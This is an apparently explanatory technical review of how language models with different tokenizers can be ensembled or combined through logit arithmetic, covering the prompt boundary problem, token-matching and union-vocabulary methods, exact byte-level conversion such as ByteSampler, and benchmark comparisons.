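*When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word *Incorrect*, which one model may write as a single token and another as *Inc*, *orr* and *ect*. The first model's probability for *Incorrect* is the probability of the whole word. The second model's probability for *Inc* covers every continuation that begins with that token, so the two probabilities measure different things.

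Suppose both models assign probability 0.6 to *Incorrect* as the next word and 0.4 to *Correct*. The first model has no token *Inc*, the second has no token *Incorrect*, and the program enters zero for each missing token.

| | *Incorrect* | *Inc* | *Correct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Product, normalised | 0 | 0 | 1 |

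The models agree completely about the text, but the most likely token in the combination is the one that starts the wrong word.

### Text cut in the wrong place

The third failure occurs when a prefix ends where the model's tokenizer would not have split the text. Hayase and colleagues demonstrate it with the small model OLMo2-1B. The model gives the token " world" a probability of about 0.03 after "Hello", but gives "ld" only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor". The extra letters should have made *world* more likely, so the second probability is at least 60 times too low.

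OLMo2's tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token and never produces "ld" after " wor". The training data therefore never contained that sequence, and the model learned not to predict "ld" after " wor". If the most likely token is always chosen, the text continues as "Hello worl,". Hayase and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem.

English speakers can mostly avoid ending a prompt in the middle of a token by stopping after a complete word, without a trailing space. That doesn't work in Chinese or Japanese, where one token can span several words, or when a programmer asks for the rest of a half-typed name. When models have different vocabularies, the problem also recurs during generation, because each token the program appends may end in the middle of another model's token.

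Earlier tests found that instruction-tuned models cope fairly well with prompts split into unusual tokens, but those prompts still ended where the text did. A cut in the middle of a word is more harmful because it affects the very next prediction.

Yun and colleagues describe a failure on a maths problem about someone called Sofia. One of the two models writes the name as a single token. The combined models produced the beginning of the name, then the character *Ã*, and kept repeating it instead of solving the problem. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar prefix.

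The character *Ã* suggests a further cause. Byte-level tokenizers display the first byte of *í* as *Ã*, so a model may have been starting the Spanish spelling *Sofía*. If the software treated that incomplete character as ordinary text, it would have passed the wrong bytes to the other model. Another example breaks down after the *I* of an iodide ion. The next character there should be a superscript minus sign, which also takes several bytes.

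### Matching tokens by spelling

One repair moves the probability of each unmatched token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. The usual measure of similarity is edit distance, the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a method called FuseLLM. The method first aligns two models' token sequences for the same text at the lowest total edit distance. At each matched position, it then transfers the candidate tokens' probabilities to the tokens with the closest spelling in the other vocabulary.

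Matching tokens by spelling is unreliable because tokens with similar spellings can have opposite meanings. In the example, turning *Incorrect* into *Correct* takes three edits, while shortening it to *Inc* takes six. The rule would therefore move the first model's 0.6 from *Incorrect* to *Correct*, the opposite of what the model predicted.

FuseLLM uses the matched probabilities to train a new model instead of combining models during generation. In *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained this way from two others. It averaged 53.9% over five benchmarks, while the two original models averaged 55.6% and 58.2%. This is only weak evidence against matching by spelling, because the training could also have caused the lower score. ThinkLogit also used matching by spelling, and it improved three target models from other developers.

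### Matching tokens by embedding

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model, and tokens used in similar ways usually have similar embeddings. Two models' embeddings aren't directly comparable, but the tokens in both vocabularies provide a way to relate them.

EVA, the method in *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* (2024), uses the tokens that two vocabularies share to learn a projection from one model's token representations to the other's. The model with the largest vocabulary is the pivot. At each step, the program converts the other models' predictions to the pivot's vocabulary and combines them there.

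DeePEn, from Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), avoids training a projection. It describes each token by its similarity to a set of shared anchor tokens, measured inside the token's own model. Each model's prediction then becomes a weighted mix of these descriptions. The mixes have the same form for every model, so DeePEn can average them. To pick a token, it converts the average back into probabilities for one model's vocabulary by gradient descent, gradually adjusting the probabilities until their description matches the average. According to Yu and colleagues, this adds between 7% and 29% to the time for each decoding step.

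Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units*, tested DeePEn on Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B and GLM-4-9B. DeePEn matched the best single model on maths (82.1%) and beat it by 0.9 points on commonsense questions and 2.2 points on symbolic puzzles.

Embeddings reflect how tokens are used, but tokens with similar uses can be wrong substitutes for each other. *Monday* and *Tuesday* occur in much the same sentences, but only one can be the right answer. A fragment like *Inc* has no clear meaning to match. Chijiwa and colleagues point out that neither spelling nor embeddings guarantee that the converted prediction is right. Neither method fixes the third failure, a badly cut prefix, because both only convert predictions.

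### Taking the union of the vocabularies

GaC, Yu and colleagues' method, builds one list of every token from every model instead of finding substitutes. For each model, the program copies the model's probabilities to the matching entries and fills the rest with zeros. It then averages the models' probabilities for each entry and picks a token. Each model's tokenizer encodes that token's text separately, and the program appends the result to that model's prefix.

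The table shows average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths and reasoning.

| Models | Better model alone | GaC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 and SOLAR 10.7B | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B and Yi 34B | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B | 68.3 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B | 68.3 | 71.1 |

The loss in the third row comes from a pair of unequal models, one of which, Qwen1.5 72B, scored only 60.6 on its own. Adding more models didn't always help. On MMLU, a combination of three small models scored 70.4% and a combination of four scored 70.0%.

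One version of GaC saves computation by combining predictions only when a chosen model gives its top token a probability of 0.5 or less. With OpenChat as the chosen model, this affected 7.7% of tokens and raised OpenChat's average from 55.6 to 58.0, but each token took about 12% longer to generate.

Yu and colleagues recognise that models may split the same word differently, but argue that this is rare enough to ignore. They ran several tokenizers on 5,000 common English words and found that every pair split more than 90% of them the same way. Yun and colleagues ran the same test on newer models, and the results depended on the pair. Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B split over 99% of the words the same way, but InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5 matched on only 40% to 60%.

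UniTE, from *Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), takes the union of only each model's most likely tokens, which avoids aligning over 100,000 vocabulary entries at each step.

Yun and colleagues found that UniTE did well on short answers and badly on long ones. When InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions directly, the combination scored 69.4%, half a point above the better model. When they wrote out their reasoning first, it scored 73.4%, 3.5 points below the better model. On MATH500 it scored 59.6%, against 74.8% for InternLM3 alone. The two tokenizers can't split a one-letter answer differently, but they may split many of the words in a long solution differently.

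GaC did better in the same tests because Yun and colleagues used the version that needs less compute, which combines predictions only when confidence is low. Confidence is usually high once a model has generated part of a word, so this version seldom combines predictions in the middle of a word.

### Why a missing token ruins a product

When the probabilities of two models are averaged, a token that only one model has keeps half its probability. This can change which token is most probable, as it did with *Correct*, but the combination can still write the word using either model's tokens.

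When the two models' probabilities are multiplied, a token missing from either vocabulary gets a score of zero, whatever probability the other model gives it. Only shared tokens remain. Qwen2.5 and Falcon3, for example, share 63,552 tokens, less than half of either vocabulary. The remaining scores are also misleading, because each model gives a shared fragment little probability when it would normally write the word as one longer token. Dividing these scores by their total then inflates them.

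Replacing the zeros with a very small number doesn't help. If the example used 10⁻⁹ instead of zero, *Correct* would still be more than 200 million times as likely as *Incorrect*.

This explains much of the disagreement about union methods. Yu and colleagues average the predictions and report gains. Chijiwa and colleagues mainly multiply them and report severe failures. With the same union vocabulary and models, however, an average scored 80.7% on GSM8K, while a product scored 27.6%. But averaging can also hurt accuracy. On ACPBench, a set of planning questions, their average scored 25.7%, while each model alone scored over 36%.

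Yun and colleagues' results need another explanation, because UniTE averages predictions and still lost accuracy on long answers. On GSM8K it scored 75.1% with InternLM3 and Qwen2.5, nearly 17 points below the better model, whereas Chijiwa and colleagues' average beat both of the models it combined. The tokenizers may have differed more in one pair than in the other, or the software may have handled partial characters differently, but neither paper tests these possibilities.

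Tuning shifts raise a similar problem when the target has a token that the small models lack. Giving that token a shift of zero leaves its logit unchanged, but this works only if the program computes the other shifts from log-probabilities. Raw logits contain arbitrary constants, which have no effect if they add the same amount to every token's shift. They no longer cancel when one token's shift is fixed at zero. For example, adding 5 to all the other shifts divides that token's odds by about 148.

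### Combining only where token boundaries agree

The method that Yun and colleagues propose, SAFE, leaves the existing repairs in place and chooses when to use them. The best single model acts as the drafter and the others check its work:

1. The drafter writes five tokens.
2. Each of the other models encodes the whole text with its own tokenizer and processes it in one pass.
3. The program looks for the first position where the text so far ends on a token boundary for every model. In *Incorrect*, the positions after *Inc* and *orr* fail this test for a model that has the whole word as one token, while the position after *ect* passes.
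4. At such a position, the program keeps the drafter's token if it is the top choice of all the other models, or if its average probability is above one half. No other token could then have a higher average.
5. Otherwise, it combines the predictions with GaC or UniTE, replaces the drafter's token with the most likely one, and lets the drafter continue from there.

Agreement on boundaries fixes the third failure but not the second, since the next token may still be *Inc* for one model and *Incorrect* for the other. So if no token's average probability reaches 0.5, SAFE adds the probabilities of longer tokens to that of a shorter token they start with. The shorter token must be one of the drafter's tokens and already have a probability above 0.1. In the example, this would raise *Inc* from 0.3 to 0.6, ahead of *Correct* at 0.4.

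The table gives average accuracy on five tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning, in which the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Models | Better model alone | UniTE | UniTE with SAFE | GaC | GaC with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9 | 75.1 | 84.2 | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 81.4 | 62.9 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| InternLM3-8B and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 82.9 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.7 |

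SAFE removes UniTE's losses, but the gain over the better model is modest, between 0.2 and 2.2 points. On MATH500, the first pair scored 77.4%, compared with 74.8% for InternLM3 alone. That is 13 more problems out of 500, with predictions combined at only 3.8% of tokens. Because SAFE combines predictions so rarely, it runs at about the speed of a single model.

Mismatched token boundaries can't be the only reason UniTE fails. Combining the models at every token seems to cause some harm even when the tokenizers agree. Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B split nearly all common words identically, yet UniTE scored 80.0% on GSM8K with this pair, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2 alone. SAFE raised the pair's score to 84.1%, still below Qwen2 alone.

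Larger models benefited less. GaC with SAFE, combining Qwen2.5-32B and EXAONE 3.5 32B, scored 81.6% on MATH500, against 80.8% for Qwen alone. On the full set of knowledge questions, it scored slightly below Qwen, which was much stronger than EXAONE in several subjects. Yun and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length.

Another version replaced the step that adds longer tokens to shorter ones with a geometric mean, which is a product of models. It averaged 82.7% on three of the tests, against 82.4% for the original version. Multiplying predictions is therefore not harmful in itself, even across vocabularies, if the program restricts it to suitable positions.

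### Combining whole words

Another approach compares units larger than tokens. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) stays close to the token level but requires all the models to generate the same string. A model whose tokens have covered less of the string takes extra steps until it catches up.

Hao and colleagues go further and combine predictions for complete words, numbers and punctuation marks, which they call minimal complete semantic units. If a model's next token is only part of a word, the model keeps generating until the word is complete. The word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In the earlier example, the second model would finish *Inc* as *Incorrect*, and if it were certain of the remaining letters, both models would give the word a probability of 0.6. The average would also be 0.6, so the combined model would choose the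 right word.

This takes little extra time in English, because about 90% of 5,000 common words are single tokens for each of the three models tested. In Chinese, every token is treated as a complete unit.

At each step, the program takes each model's five most likely words and measures the KL divergence between every pair of models. It keeps the predictions that are within 0.1 of each other, on the assumption that models tend to agree on right answers and differ on wrong ones. If no two are that close, it keeps them all. Then it averages the remaining predictions and picks the most likely word.

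| Average accuracy | Best model alone | GaC | DeePEn | Whole words with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82.1 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| Commonsense | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| Symbolic puzzles | 74.6 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 78.5 |

Hao and colleagues also report results for three tests without the selection step, which show the effect of using whole words. Averaging all three models' predictions for words scored 90.8% on maths word problems, 74.9% on commonsense questions and 81.0% on puzzles about a table of penguins. GaC scored 89.8%, 73.1% and 83.1%, so whole words were better on the first two tests and worse on the third. Adding the selection step raised the whole-word scores to 91.6%, 76.0% and 83.0%.

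The selection rule counts predictions as close only if they are nearly identical, because the program gives any word missing from a model's top five a probability of 10⁻⁹. If a word has a probability of just 1% in one model and is missing from the other's list, it adds 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹), or about 0.16, to the divergence, which is usually enough to exceed the threshold.

The method's formula for a word's probability is also incomplete. Suppose a model splits *counter* into the tokens *count* and *er*. Its probability for the token *count* then covers both the words *count* and *counter*, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities doesn't separate them. The formula would also need the probability that the word ends after its last token. Exact conversion between vocabularies has to account for such overlaps.

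Combining models can also fail because they phrase their answers differently, even if they share a vocabulary. Hao and colleagues describe a case in which three models continue the words "The final option is". One assigns a probability of 0.8 to B, the wrong answer, and another assigns 0.7 to D, the right answer. The third assigns 0.75 to the word *actually* because its phrasing puts the letter later. The predictions are too far apart for the program to discard any, so it averages all three and picks B.

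## Can two models be given a common vocabulary without changing what they say?

An exact conversion keeps the probability that a model assigns to every text and changes only the units the text is split into. Matching tokens by spelling or embedding, by contrast, changes the model's predictions in ways that are hard to control. The simplest common unit for an exact conversion is the byte. Computers store all text as bytes, each with one of 256 values, so two models that predict the next byte share a vocabulary, and a program can add, subtract or average their predictions.

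### Adding up the token sequences that cover a text

Chijiwa and colleagues illustrate conversion with a toy model that writes only 0s and 1s. Its vocabulary has four tokens: 0, 1, 00 and 001. The tokenizer works from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits, so it encodes the text 001 as a single token. The model makes these predictions:

| Next token | 0 | 1 | 00 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
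| At the start of the text | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After the token 00 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The zero comes from the tokenizer. It never splits 001, so the token 1 never follows the token 00 in training.

We now treat each digit as a byte. The text begins with 0 if the first token is 0, 00 or 001, with total probability 0.9. It begins with 00 if the first token is 00 or 001, with total probability 0.8. The token 0 doesn't count here because the tokenizer would have taken 00 instead of two separate 0s. The text begins with 001 only if the first token is 001, with probability 0.3.

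Dividing each total by the one before it gives the next-digit probabilities. After 0, the probability of another 0 is 0.8/0.9 = 0.889. After 00, the probability of a 1 is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A program that encoded 00 and read off the model's next prediction would have given that 1 a probability of zero, which is the prompt boundary problem again.

The same calculation works for any string *s*. A token sequence covers *s* if its decoded text begins with *s* and if it would fall short of the end of *s* without its last token. If *C*(*s*) is the set of valid sequences that cover *s*, then

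$$P(\text{text begins with } s) = \sum_{T \in C(s)} P(T),$$

where *P*(*T*) is the product of the model's predictions for the tokens in *T*. Every text that begins with *s* has one valid encoding, which starts with exactly one of these sequences, so the sum counts each text once. The probability of a next byte *b* is the total for *s* followed by *b*, divided by the total for *s*. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, prove this formula for any deterministic tokenizer.

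With a real vocabulary, the sum is much longer. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) counts 36,608 sequences of GPT-2 tokens that cover "Hello, worl", including invalid ones. The sequence that ends in the token for *world* has 98.2% of the probability, so the converted model correctly predicts a *d*.

### How ByteSampler keeps the sum small

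The number of covering sequences grows exponentially with the length of the string if the sum includes invalid ones. ByteSampler, the method that Hayase and colleagues developed, leaves them out. It arranges the valid sequences in a tree, which one can picture as the result of three steps:

1. Start with all possible token sequences, with a new branch wherever two sequences differ.
2. Remove the branches that don't match the string, and end each remaining branch at the first token that extends beyond the string.
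3. Remove every branch that contains an invalid pair of neighbouring tokens.

To predict the next byte, the program groups the remaining sequences by the first byte after the string and adds up the probabilities in each group.

The tree stays small because a BPE tokenizer only has to look a limited distance ahead, $L_0$ bytes, to settle its next token. Text further than $L_0$ bytes from the end of the string has only one valid encoding, which forms a trunk that all the branches share. The tree can branch near the end, but at most one valid sequence stops at each byte, since a valid sequence is the tokenizer's own encoding of its text. Each of these sequences can continue with at most |V| final tokens, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The part outside the trunk therefore has at most $(L_0+1)|V|$ edges, however long the text is.

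That could still be hundreds of thousands of edges, but one run of the model scores every possible final token after a given sequence. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of places the tree branches from, which is small. Hayase and colleagues measured it on 10,000 random 100-character passages from the training text of the OLMo2 models. Most of the passages ended in the middle of a word. With ordinary encoding, the model had to process 23.51 tokens per passage, and ByteSampler added 0.72. Summing over invalid sequences as well would have required about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

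The program updates the tree as it generates text instead of rebuilding it. It extends the branches that the new byte has reached, removes those that don't match, and moves tokens into the trunk once only one possibility remains.

The conversion hardly affects prediction quality. On English text, OLMo2-1B has a loss of 0.85 bits per character when it predicts ordinary tokens and 0.87 when ByteSampler predicts characters from any position. Directly encoding text cut off at those positions raises the loss to 6.94. ByteSampler's most likely next character was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the best approximate method, which removes the last two tokens and generates them again. Results for a Qwen3 model on Chinese were similar, with 3.50 bits per character for ordinary tokens and 3.43 for ByteSampler.

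### Two earlier ways to compute the sum

Phan and colleagues also leave out invalid sequences, but search for the valid ones from right to left. If the last token starts right after byte *i*, the tokens before it must be the tokenizer's own encoding of the first *i* bytes, because any other encoding would be invalid. The program tries each possible starting point, encodes the text before it, and looks up the tokens that begin with the text after it. After this search, each further byte takes only one run of the model.

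They tested the conversion on a small model trained on tokens from an artificial random process, whose true probabilities were known. In this process, each letter depends only on the previous three. The model's own predictions were badly distorted after some prefixes, while the converted predictions closely matched the true probabilities.

Vieira and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an exact conversion should count invalid sequences, since a trained model sometimes generates them. The full sum then has too many terms to compute, so they approximate it by keeping only the *K* most probable groups of sequences after each byte. Sequences in the same group differ only in their unfinished last token. In tests on four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the error levelled off once *K* reached about 8.

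Hayase and colleagues compared this approximation with ByteSampler on a small Llama 3 model. When *K* was 3 or more, the approximation had the same loss as ByteSampler, 0.986 nats per byte. ByteSampler processed 620 bytes per second, while the approximation processed 118 with *K* at 3 and 4.7 with *K* at 128. Most of ByteSampler's speed advantage comes from reading existing text, since generating 500 bytes without a prompt took 14.2 seconds with ByteSampler and 15.5 with the approximation at *K* = 3.

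The comparison with Phan and colleagues' method is rougher, because no model works with both programs. With models of about 7 billion parameters, ByteSampler generated 37.1 bytes per second and their method generated 13.8.

Researchers have not settled how much probability invalid sequences hold. Vieira and colleagues found that counting them significantly improved predictions of Wikipedia text, and that the most likely encoding of this text was often invalid. But when Hayase and colleagues blocked invalid next tokens, the loss changed by only 0.0003 nats per byte for OLMo2-1B and 0.0002 for the 7B model. The choice of text may explain part of the disagreement. Hayase and colleagues used text from the models' own training data, while the Wikipedia collection has unusual spacing around its punctuation. Combined models can also produce unusual text, so the smaller estimate may not hold for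 them.

### Keeping the tokens that both models have

Generating text one byte at a time is slow, because an average English token contains more than four characters. Chijiwa and colleagues generalise the conversion to any subset of a model's vocabulary. Two models can then use all the tokens they share, including long ones.

In the toy example, suppose another model lacks the token 001. The converted model has to write 001 as 00 followed by 1, so the removed token's probability goes to 00, its first piece:

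| First token | Original model | After removing 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 001 | 0.3 | none |

If the converted model generates 00, the original model might have chosen the token 00, or it might have chosen 001, of which 00 is only the first part. The next prediction has to allow for both. For each continuation, the program adds up the probabilities of the original sequences that fit it, then divides by the total for all continuations, 0.8.

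| Next token after 00 | Original sequences that fit | Total | Divided by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 then 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 001 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 00 | 00 then 00, or 00 then 001 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.25 |

We can check the conversion by comparing the probability that a text begins with 000 in each model. In the original model, this happens whenever the first token is 00, which has probability 0.5. In the converted model, the first token must be 00 and the second must be 0 or 00, which has probability 0.8 × (0.375 + 0.25) = 0.5.

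Simply deleting 001 and rescaling the other probabilities would give 0.143, 0.143 and 0.714 for the first token. The token 1 would still have a probability of zero after 00, so the model would never begin a text with 001, although the original does so 30% of the time.

Chijiwa and colleagues prove that their conversion leaves the distribution over texts unchanged, provided the original model assigns no probability to invalid sequences. Converting to bytes is the special case in which the subset contains only single-byte tokens. Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 share 99,162 tokens, nearly all of OLMo2's vocabulary, but Phi-2 and Yi-1.5 share only 32,932. With Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B, using common tokens almost doubled the speed, from 17.0 bytes per second to 33.5.

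In practice, Chijiwa and colleagues use an approximate program that considers only the *K* most likely original tokens at each step. The choice of *K* matters when the program samples at random. Falcon3-7B alone scores 47.5% on GSM8K when it samples at a temperature of 1. Converted to bytes with *K* at 1, it scored 78.1%. The higher score is a sign of distortion, because keeping only the top token turns random sampling into something close to greedy decoding. With *K* at 250, the score was 50.2%, much closer to the original. They set *K* to 300 in their main tests.

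Another option is to convert one model's predictions into another model's tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes methods that compute the probability of a text in any BPE encoding, whichever tokenizer the model uses. If the new vocabulary is a subset of the model's own, the result is exact and takes a fixed number of model runs per token. For other vocabularies, the paper gives a lossless method and a faster approximation. Its experiments are on training one model to imitate another, but in logit arithmetic the same idea might let the large target model keep its own vocabulary, so that only the two small models would need converting.

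### Do exact combinations score better?

Chijiwa and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B provides the clearest comparison because it applies exact and inexact methods to the same models. The inexact products either fill in zeros for missing tokens, as the union methods do, or delete the tokens that the models don't share and rescale.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | ACPBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
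| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 71.3 | 27.9 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Falcon3-7B alone | 76.7 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| Product, union with zeros | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 1.9 |
| Product, unshared tokens deleted | 24.9 | 21.7 | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| Product, exact, bytes | 82.5 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Product, exact, common tokens | 81.1 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 42.0 |
| Average, exact, common tokens | 81.9 | 31.6 | 36.7 | 42.6 |

Exact conversion removes the collapse on all four tests, but the exact products beat both models only on the two maths tests. They do not beat the better model on ACPBench or on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most of those shortfalls are small enough to be sampling error, since ACPBench had 700 questions and MMLU-Pro 1,400.

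Part of the gain on GSM8K comes from converting from tokens to bytes. Falcon3-7B alone rises from 76.7% to 78.9% when it generates bytes, because choosing the most likely byte at each step doesn't always produce the same text as choosing the most likely token. Adding Qwen accounts for the other 3.6 points of the 5.8-point gain.

A common vocabulary makes it possible to combine two models' predictions, but whether the combination helps also depends on the pair. On GSM8K, the common-token product of Phi-2 and Yi-1.5-6B scored 61.6%, almost five points above the better model alone. The product of OLMo2-13B and Falcon3-7B scored 69.4%, below either model alone.

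Averages of byte predictions show a similar pattern. Phan and colleagues averaged the predictions of the two best of three models on each test. On MMLU the average scored 65.4%, two points above the better model. On GSM8K it scored 55.8%, below the 61.5% that Yi-1.5-6B scored alone, because the other model, Mistral 7B, scored only 39.0%.

Hayase and colleagues averaged three small untuned models, always choosing the most likely byte:

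| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo2-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Average of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97.4 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 97.8 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 47.0 | 40.9 | 29.9 | 47.9 |
| Quiz questions (Jeopardy) | 27.4 | 32.7 | 26.4 | 34.7 |
| Last word of a story (LAMBADA) | 72.7 | 62.8 | 51.0 | 75.5 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 84.5 | 80.2 | 69.4 | 83.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 38.9 | 53.5 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
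| Completing facts (WikidataQA) | 68.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 71.9 |

The combination beats the best single model on five of the seven tests, but only three of those gains, on quiz questions, stories and facts, are larger than the margin of error of up to 1.4 points. The best single model varies from test to test, but the combination is never far behind it and averages 66.3% over the seven tests, compared with 62.4% for Qwen3. This makes the combination useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model suits a task.

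### Tuning Llama with a pair of OLMo models

Exact conversion also makes it possible to add a tuning shift from one developer's models to another developer's model. Hayase and colleagues used the untuned Llama 3.1 8B as the target, OLMo2-1B-Instruct as the small tuned model, and OLMo2-1B as the small untuned model. They converted all three to bytes with ByteSampler and applied the shift at each byte.

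| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo2-1B tuned | Llama plus shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.88 ± 0.18 | 33.5 ± 0.9 | 33.5 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 2.7 | 76.6 ± 2.2 |
| MMLU | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 35.2 ± 0.8 | 59.5 ± 0.8 |

The GSM8K result is strong evidence that a shift can transfer between families. The combination scores about 21 points above the untuned target and 25 above the small tuned model, so it uses something from both. The GSM8K prompts contained five worked examples, so the untuned target had a format to follow. The MMLU gain is harder to interpret. The untuned target's 27.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it may mostly reflect answers in the wrong form, because the prompts had no examples. The small tuned model is the better comparison on MMLU, and the combination beats it by 24 points.

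On AlpacaEval 2, the combination and the small tuned model have the same score and margin of error to one decimal place, which doesn't fit the claim by Hayase and colleagues that the combination "consistently outperforms" the small tuned model. In this test, a language model compares answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model, and the score is the percentage of wins after a correction for length. If the figures are right, the 8B model added nothing measurable on such requests, which would be consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' finding that helpfulness depends mostly on the size of the tuned model. The tie could also be a coincidence or an error in the table.

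Hayase and colleagues don't report a score for Llama 3.1 8B tuned directly with the OLMo2 recipe, so we can't tell how much of the benefit carried over. They also don't test the same three models with tokens matched by spelling, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain depends on exact conversion.

### The choice of unit changes a product

An exact conversion to a common vocabulary preserves each model's distribution over texts, but not the distribution that results from multiplying the models' predictions step by step. This is because the product is rescaled at each step, and the choice of unit determines where those steps fall and how each one divides the possible continuations.

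The toy model shows how large the effect can be. Call it model A, and suppose model B is the same except at the start of the text, where it gives 00 a probability of 0.3 and 001 a probability of 0.5. Text from A begins with 001 30% of the time, and text from B 50% of the time, whether they write in their own tokens, in bytes or without the token 001. The product of the two models, with a weight of 1 on each, depends on the unit:

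| Unit for the product | Probability that the text begins with 001 |
|---|---|
| Original four tokens | 0.47 |
| Bytes | 0.49 |
| Three tokens, without 001 | 0.64 |

The third figure is so high because of how the three-token vocabulary divides the text that can follow 00, which is either a 1 or another 0. The 1 has its own token, with totals of 0.3 in A and 0.5 in B, so its product is 0.15. The models can write another 0 with either of two tokens, 0 or 00. The token 0 has totals of 0.30 in A and 0.18 in B, and the token 00 has totals of 0.20 and 0.12, so their products are 0.054 and 0.024, which add up to only 0.078. If a single token had covered both cases, its product would have been 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, the same as for the 1. Multiplying predictions therefore gives less weight to a continuation that the vocabulary splits between several tokens than it would if one token covered it.

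Averaging A and B gives 40% with all three units, because the two models agree on everything up to the third digit. When models disagree earlier, a step-by-step average also depends on the unit.

Neither bytes nor common tokens were consistently better for the products that Chijiwa and colleagues tested. On GSM8K, bytes scored 2.8 points higher than common tokens for OLMo2-13B with Falcon3-7B, but 1.1 points lower for Qwen2.5-3B with OLMo2-13B. Temperature also rescales predictions at each step, so its effect depends on the unit too. When Hayase and colleagues had a Qwen3 model complete code at a temperature of 0.7, it passed 81.0% of the tests with the temperature applied to bytes and 79.0% with it applied to tokens. For a single model, ByteSampler can apply temperature to either unit, because it can adjust the token probabilities before adding them up.

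Combining the models' probabilities for complete texts avoids the problem, because an exact conversion doesn't change those probabilities. Chan and colleagues' sequential Monte Carlo method approximates this combination on bytes when the models' vocabularies differ.

### Tokenizers, special tokens and speed

The efficient methods depend on how BPE works. The test that checks one pair of tokens at a time fails for other kinds of tokenizer, such as Unigram and WordPiece. BPE tokenizers also vary. ByteSampler supports the type that Llama 3, Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek models use, while Phan and colleagues' method supports the type in Llama 2, Mistral and Yi. Hayase and colleagues list Gemma 1 to 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that fit neither type. The approximation by Vieira and colleagues is slower but more general, because it only requires every token to add at least one character to the text.

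The rules for splitting text before merging cause much of the difficulty, because they can depend on what comes next. OLMo2's tokenizer normally encodes two spaces as one token, so two single-space tokens are invalid, but it does produce two single-space tokens when a digit follows. ByteSampler keeps both possibilities in its tree until the next bytes determine which is valid. Phan and colleagues' method assumes that every prefix of a valid token sequence is also valid, which is false here.

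Control tokens have no bytes to convert, so ByteSampler adds them to the 256 byte values as extra options. It takes their probabilities from the branch of the tree that ends exactly where the text does. ByteSampler automatically matches the two models' markers for the start and end of a text. Someone has to specify which of the other control tokens, such as the markers around a message or a passage of reasoning, mean the same thing in both models.

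Conversion also requires the probabilities of more tokens than some companies release. The probability of a byte is the sum of the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with it. With probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, as in the experiment that applied a tuning shift to GPT-3.5, the sum would be a rough approximation.

The largest practical drawback is speed. With Llama 3.1 8B, Hayase and colleagues generated 512 bytes in 2.85 seconds with ordinary tokens and 13.7 seconds one byte at a time. This is close to the smallest slowdown possible, because the model has to run once for each byte instead of once for each token. The delay may not matter for short answers, but it would be severe for long reasoning. An average ThinkLogit answer to an AIME 2025 problem already takes about 13 minutes, and the same slowdown would increase that to about an hour.
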